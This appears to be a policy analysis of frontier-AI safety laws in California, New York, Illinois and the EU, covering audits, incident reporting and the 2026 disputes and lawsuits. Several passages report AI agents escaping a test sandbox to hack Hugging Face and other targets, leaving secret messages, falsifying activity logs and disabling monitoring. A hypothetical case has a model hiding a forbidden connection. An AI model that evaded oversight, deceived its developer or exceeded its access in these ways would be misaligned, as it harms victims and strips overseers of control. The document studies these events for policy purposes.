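SB 53 was stronger in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it on September 29. At a committee hearing on July 16, its author, Senator Wiener, agreed to amendments that would have made it considerably more demanding. The most important would have required each large developer, from January 1, 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and identified any passage too vague to judge compliance. The second task was a clever addition, since a company can make a promise almost impossible to break by wording it loosely. The auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the attorney general.

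The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, but acknowledged that qualified AI auditors were scarce. Commenters on the California report that spring had complained that evaluation standards were missing and access to the models was poor. The committee answered that a legal requirement would help create the market for auditors, and it chose 2030 as the start date to give them four years to prepare.

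The audit clause was a dormant duty triggered by a date. A date has advantages as a trigger because everyone knows when it has arrived, no test has to detect it, and no official can invoke it early for political reasons. But a date chosen for the convenience of auditors has no connection to when dangerous models arrive. In the earlier worked example, *q* was the probability that a trigger works in time if powerful AI is near. For a date, *q* can be no higher than the probability that the danger comes after it. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would put that probability close to zero for an audit in 2030. The clause was therefore suited only to long timelines, on which a four-year wait would do almost no harm.

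By the committee's hearing in September, the audits had disappeared from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them among many changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns:

- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and the Department of Technology's annual recommendations took its place.
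- Risk assessments of internally used models, which companies would have had to publish, became confidential summaries.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

The enacted law dropped a less noticed reporting duty that may matter more for rules with triggers. The July amendments had added a fifth kind of critical safety incident, "attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" for the first time. A developer would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general that its model had crossed a threshold the developer itself had set. Any later law that took effect at such a threshold could have relied on these reports. The state may still learn of the crossing from a quarterly summary or from the transparency report at release, but either could come months later.

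Two other July provisions are missing from the final text. One would have required companies to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control. SB 1047 would have gone much further by requiring an actual ability to shut models down. The other would have required companies to publish their reasons for deciding to release a model and the limits of the assessments behind that decision. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

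Most of these cuts made compliance cheaper, which strengthens the case for SB 53 if powerful AI is decades away. Cutting the threshold report is harder to defend on those grounds. Companies with capability thresholds already test for them, so they would only have had to send one short message each time a model crossed a threshold.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a tougher bill. An early version, which the California committee used for comparison, required independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency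 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum and says she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the act on condition that those changes pass.

New York's amending bill was introduced on January 8 and became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended act requires safety frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. But New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, against California's 15 days, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure. The shorter deadline helps most when an incident is still unfolding, though it leaves engineers less time to work out what happened.

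New York also created a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers have to register with the office. It can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California gave no agency a comparable general power. If the office hires people who understand frontier models, New York should be able to fix unclear requirements without another bill.

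Illinois is the third state to impose such duties and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, was introduced in January 2025 and won final passage on May 29, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). That is nearly three years after the bill was introduced, which is a long time for anyone who expects short AI timelines.

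The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, whereas California's abandoned clause would not have guaranteed the public access to an outsider's account.

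In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could still receive a clean report.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with its whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits as well as incident reports. A future federal rule that covered only incident reporting could replace California's reporting duty while leaving Illinois's requirements unchanged.

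The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoting the California report, notes that the EU regulator can also consider a model's abilities, training data and number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert it to a risky model below the EU threshold. This flexibility makes the rule less likely to become outdated if dangerous models arrive late and need less computing power than today's.

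The European duties go beyond disclosure. A company has to evaluate its model, including through *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, and send it with a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summarised versions only if this is necessary to manage the risks. As a result, the AI Office can see much more than American regulators can, though the public may see less in Europe than in the United States.

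| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
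| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Registration | None | Yes | Yes, with annual renewal | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Annual compliance audit | None | None | Yes | None, but the Code generally expects outside evaluation of models |
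| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $2 billion, the European maximum would be about $60 million. The American fines are small enough for such a company to treat as a business expense, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably the main deterrent.

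### One developer's year

Suppose a privately held company called Alder has revenue of $2 billion and is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It operates in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. The year is 2028, when all the duties in the table apply.

In January, Alder's safety framework is public on its website. Alder renews its disclosure statement in Illinois, listing its offices, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company and three people officials can contact. The state's public list of developers includes Alder but omits the contact details. Alder also hires its auditor.

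In February, a test shows that Alder's unfinished model can help a novice with a biological weapon well enough to cross the company's own threshold. Neither California nor Illinois requires Alder to report this right away. Alder's engineers add safeguards, and its researchers start using the model for their own work.

In April, Alder sends California and Illinois its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. If Alder's assessment covers the biological threshold, officials in both states learn about it then, two months after the test. Journalists cannot get the summary through either state's public-records law.

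Alder releases the model in May with a system card that doubles as its transparency report. The public first learns then that the model crossed the threshold, what safeguards Alder added, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The AI Office in Brussels receives a much fuller report.

In July, Alder's security staff discover that a copy of the model doing internal research has altered its activity logs to hide its use of a forbidden network connection. The model deceived its developer and undermined monitoring outside a test. Alder's managers disagree about whether it also demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement. The public won't be told either way, but if the managers decide that it did, they have 72 hours to inform New York and Illinois and 15 days to inform California. Otherwise, the states will find out only if one of the safety staff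 contacts an attorney general.

An intruder copies the weights of Alder's model in September. No one has been hurt, so the theft is not a critical safety incident under California or Illinois law. But Alder has signed the European Code, so it has to report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days. California officials may have to learn of the theft from the EU, even though much of the industry is based in their state.

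In November, Alder decides that one of its safeguards is slowing down customers and removes it from the framework. It publishes the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Critics can object and customers can leave, but these laws give no state official the power to make Alder restore the safeguard.

In December, the auditor reports that Alder substantially complied with its framework, including the weaker version from November. Alder publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report in January 2029. California and Illinois produce their annual incident reports around the same time, but the laws cover so few companies that officials have to keep the details vague to preserve anonymity. If Alder did report the altered logs in July, a careful reader may be able to tell that a model deceived its developer during the year, but probably not which developer or how.

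## What have disclosure and incident reporting revealed so far?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, says the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks for later policies. A fair test of the law is therefore what officials and the public have learned because of it, and whether they learned it early enough to act. By that standard, the published frameworks have been moderately useful, but the public has so far learned nothing from the incident reports.

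### Published frameworks and uncounted reports

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but mostly not because of SB 53. The major American companies promised such documents at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before the law took effect. Since January, the law has exposed large developers to fines for breaking their own frameworks.

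This gave companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that compares AI companies' promises with their behaviour. Her *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic did not use its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remained voluntary, and only its vague ones were enforceable. Gallagher is campaigning for stricter rules, but the incentive she describes is real, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise any company to do the same.

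Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports developers have filed. The reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If developers have filed no reports, they may be complying, because few events qualify, or they may be hiding incidents that do.

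The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Attorney General Rob Bonta's preparations to enforce the state's new AI laws. He planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", though they would still need a reason to start investigating.

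### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against *misalignment*, which here means the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

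OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

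Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

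The allegation is therefore unproven, but OpenAI's defence has a weakness. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report for the model whose release that reading excused, so the explanation is poor evidence of what the framework meant beforehand. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the disputed sentence before the release and publishing a justification, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

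OpenAI's defence became harder to use for later models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models that attacked another company in July had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The July models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not show that it had long-range autonomy in February.

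Gallagher found similar discrepancies at Google and xAI. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. Elon Musk's company xAI had set itself a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, it released a programming model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model built for coding. The release couldn't have violated SB 53 because it happened in August 2025.

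A single advocacy group, the Midas Project, made these comparisons, so they deserve some caution. They are still evidence that publication is useful, because the group could find each discrepancy only by comparing a written promise with a product. No independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model's release, so the company's interpretation usually prevails for as long as it matters commercially.

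### The Hugging Face attack

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

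The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, before hearing about it from OpenAI. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. The attack caused none of the harm that the first three require, so OpenAI had to report it only if it counted as the fourth, deception by the model.

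The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although KQED reported that it excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena argued that it had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. They were less sure whether the agents' behaviour counted as deceptive, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered the required increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties.

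At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. About two weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Hundreds of agents also attacked a company for days without human direction, which is fairly direct evidence of the danger described in SB 53's cyberattack clause. A company could have justified either reporting the attack or not reporting it.

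Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. A company does not have to report anything until it has established that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but incident reports are meant to help people find out such things.

A mandatory report would also have contained little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know, including how OpenAI discovered the breach, how long that took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The voluntary investigation answered only some of these questions. METR and Redwood described the agents' behaviour in detail but said little about OpenAI's. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked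 or how well it had investigated and corrected the problem.

### Other intrusions

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. No one reported deaths or billion-dollar losses. These breaches fit the fourth category even less well than the attack on Hugging Face, because a model in a misconfigured test can attack a real system without deceiving its developer. Anthropic disclosed the breaches to the public, apparently without being legally required to.

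In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which its agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident or those at Anthropic and Meta.

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The attorney general's office separately refers to access to government databases containing sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). SB 53 has no category for privacy breaches or intrusions into government computers. OpenAI would have had to report the access only if it hurt someone, caused more than a billion dollars in losses, or involved the models deceiving the company in the way the fourth category describes.

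One of OpenAI's later disclosures fits that category better. In early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, the only remaining question would be whether the incident met the category's condition on catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

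For the same reason, the public could not have learned of any of these events through SB 53's incident reports in 2026, even if every company had filed them.

### California sues OpenAI

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company. He sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court.

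He brings neither of his two claims under SB 53. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value.

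The investigation has produced an incident count that SB 53 did not. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The count covers incidents that OpenAI itself reported, not all of which were cyberattacks. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI could have had 80 such incidents without having to report any to the state under SB 53, except those where a model's deception qualified.

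The state says OpenAI has otherwise provided little. In its complaint, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop, the state describes the company's subpoena responses as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

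Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The court could count violations differently. Bonta's more important requests are for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for the company to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. Such an order could directly affect how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

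Older laws were broad enough to allow the lawsuit, which could support the view that special AI laws are unnecessary. But Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face had discovered the attack and made it public. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, the attack might never have been discovered. The suit also came four months after the attack, and a decision could take much longer. That delay may be acceptable on long timelines, but not if the next generation of models is much more dangerous and only months away.

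### The main objections and the replies

The high threshold for reportable incidents has the fewest defenders. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Officials would have trouble finding the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones, but the Hugging Face attack was serious. Arnold and Llerena argue that such short reports are little burden to companies, so the law could require them for many more events. OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to propose reporting of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

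Critics also complain that companies write the standards they are supposed to meet. Gallagher warns that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its thin compliance framework would probably find nothing wrong. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that this flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best safety practices. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an expert body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar body for AI would answer Ball's objection in principle, but accountants agree far more about what makes accounts honest than AI researchers do about what makes a model safe.

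Confidentiality is easier to defend, because it encourages candour and keeps security flaws out of public view. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for it, but they note that outside experts helped greatly in analysing the Hugging Face attack because the discussion was public. They also criticise state laws that limit officials' sharing of companies' assessments of internally used models. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists the reports that officials may pass to the federal government, but the list does not mention companies' summaries of the risks from internal use. If one of those summaries contained the first sign of a model speeding up its own development, the Office of Emergency Services might have no clear authority to share it with the federal government.

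Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower statute would help an engineer who reported an intrusion into another company's computers, since that is plausibly a crime. It would do less for an engineer who reported that their employer's monitoring was too weak to catch the next intrusion.

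Wiener defended SB 53 in more general terms to KQED, saying he had produced a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. By September, he had also told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, a claim that is plausible but impossible to check.

The Carnegie group that includes Ziosi is largely sympathetic to SB 53. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the California report that inspired the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The group calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and believes much depends on how California implements it, including how detailed the state expects frameworks to be and how it sorts information about incidents. They also say the state still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

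The Carnegie group says the "trust but verify" approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. ARI's earlier criticism that SB 53 has no systematic way to do so better describes what happened in 2026. Officials could receive documents and go to court, but no one was routinely required to inspect a company and check whether its documents were accurate.

### When does disclosure change what companies do?

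Decades of research on disclosure rules in other industries have produced mixed results. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil concluded that these rules work best when both the people who receive the information and the organisations that disclose it use it in their everyday decisions. For example, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts reduced their violations of drinking-water standards by 30 to 44 percent when they had to mail customers an annual report on water quality.

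The evidence for a more famous success, restaurant hygiene grades, is doubtful. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display the grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with better data and found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, which made the following years look unusually healthy.

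Disclosure can also make conduct worse. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. Surgeons and hospitals could improve their results by avoiding the sickest patients. The study found that they chose healthier patients, and that outcomes were worse for seriously ill patients.

SB 53 has few of the features that helped in Massachusetts. Most customers of an AI company will never read its safety framework, and the Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to change anything after reading an incident report. The most likely readers with any influence are watchdog groups, journalists and the attorney general, who can embarrass a company or sue it. All of them can use the frameworks, but only the attorney general can also see the incident reports.

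The law also gives companies an incentive like the surgeons'. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as Anthropic's compliance framework suggests. It can also assess its models less thoroughly, because it only has to summarise for the state whatever assessments it makes. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments. They also favour regular reports on unreleased models, which METR has supported because they give companies less reason to rush an assessment just before a release.

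## Why did AI companies take different sides on SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

SB 53 required little of the leading AI companies beyond what they had already promised. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, promoted the bill in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, as a way to create a "level playing field" by writing voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

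The companies still disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI asked California to accept other arrangements instead, and the main trade groups wanted it changed or stopped. A year later, OpenAI asked the state to make the law stricter.

### Letters and statements on SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI had already differed over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill that August in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which stressed the company's support for federal regulation. Anthropic leaned toward supporting the bill, with reservations, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The company had objected to a planned state body whose detailed guidance California could have enforced before any harm occurred. Lawmakers removed that body and narrowed enforcement, but Anthropic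 still worried about powers that had moved to another agency.

In early 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI rules (Tech.co, *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*). On August 11, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote to Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), did not name SB 53. He proposed that California treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The obvious agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangers to national security.

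Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests that no state could, because some tests require sensitive information and security expertise. He also wrote that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" emerging from about 1,000 state bills.

He was right about testing, since California's emergency office could hardly evaluate a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. But SB 53 was mainly a disclosure law. A testing agreement with CAISI would not by itself make a company publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers, and signing the European Code would not guarantee publication either. OpenAI was already working with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's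 requirements almost immediately. The enacted law allows this kind of substitution only for incident reporting.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8. It preferred federal regulation, but wrote that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could feel growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

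Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but wanted three changes later. It worried that the compute threshold could miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. Only days before the endorsement, lawmakers had weakened the bill by removing independent audits, the requirement that would have constrained Anthropic most. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* notes that technology companies had fought such requirements. Anthropic, the most supportive company in the industry, did not ask lawmakers to restore the audits.

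Trade groups were harder to satisfy. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations as opposed unless it was amended. The legislature amended the bill heavily, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* still listed the Chamber of Commerce, the Leadership Group and the trade association TechNet as opponents when Newsom signed it on September 29.

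Individual companies were friendlier once the bill was law. Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI supported it only after the signing, according to The Next Web. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal rules first, to avoid a mixture of state laws and keep pace with China, according to a summary by AllMind. There is much less on the public record about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company's silence is weak evidence that it was neutral, because a trade group can oppose a bill without any member having to object publicly.

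### The RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53, and Anthropic did not endorse it in that form. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position, but that he found the bill too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Governor Hochul's amendments then brought it close to California's law. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported.

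The act's lead sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had meanwhile run for Congress in Manhattan. His main opponent in the industry was Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate). *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) lists among its funders OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Its advertisements largely avoided the subject and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir.

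Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the following amounts for the race:

| Super PAC | Side | Spending | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Perplexity and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | More than $13 million | Part of the Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly |
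| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement |

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores had 35 percent. Super PACs that favoured AI safety had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had backed Lasher with at least $10 million. With that included, the outside money on each side was almost equal.

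Lasher also had the support of Hochul and the district's retiring representative, so the result is weak evidence of what the AI money achieved. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31 percent on the eve of the election. The attacks had made him nationally known and attracted most of the money spent to support him. Transformer thinks the group was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to other politicians. If so, the warning had mixed results, because Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company.

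The race also complicates OpenAI's account of its own record. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign against the politician most closely associated with a law that OpenAI says it supported. The Brockmans' donations were not the company's, and a person can support a law while opposing its sponsor's election. But Brown and colleagues report that Leading the Future was hostile to Bores because of his AI legislation.

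### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI described its new approach on July 15, 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which called it "reverse federalism". Large states pass very similar laws, and national companies then follow the shared requirements everywhere. Congress can eventually turn this unofficial standard into federal law. Lehane counted California, New York and Illinois as the first three states to do this and listed three elements for other states to copy: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits.

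Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had followed OpenAI's conduct during the SB 53 debate, wrote that this seemed "kinda like normal federalism to me". But Lehane also wanted states to observe an unusual limit. He warned them against "policy creep" beyond the common elements and against doing technical reviews that federal experts could do better. A state that followed this advice could copy Illinois but would have trouble going further.

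Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems the next day. On August 21, exactly two years after its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect the models better throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI company to request changes to the law. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to pass anything.

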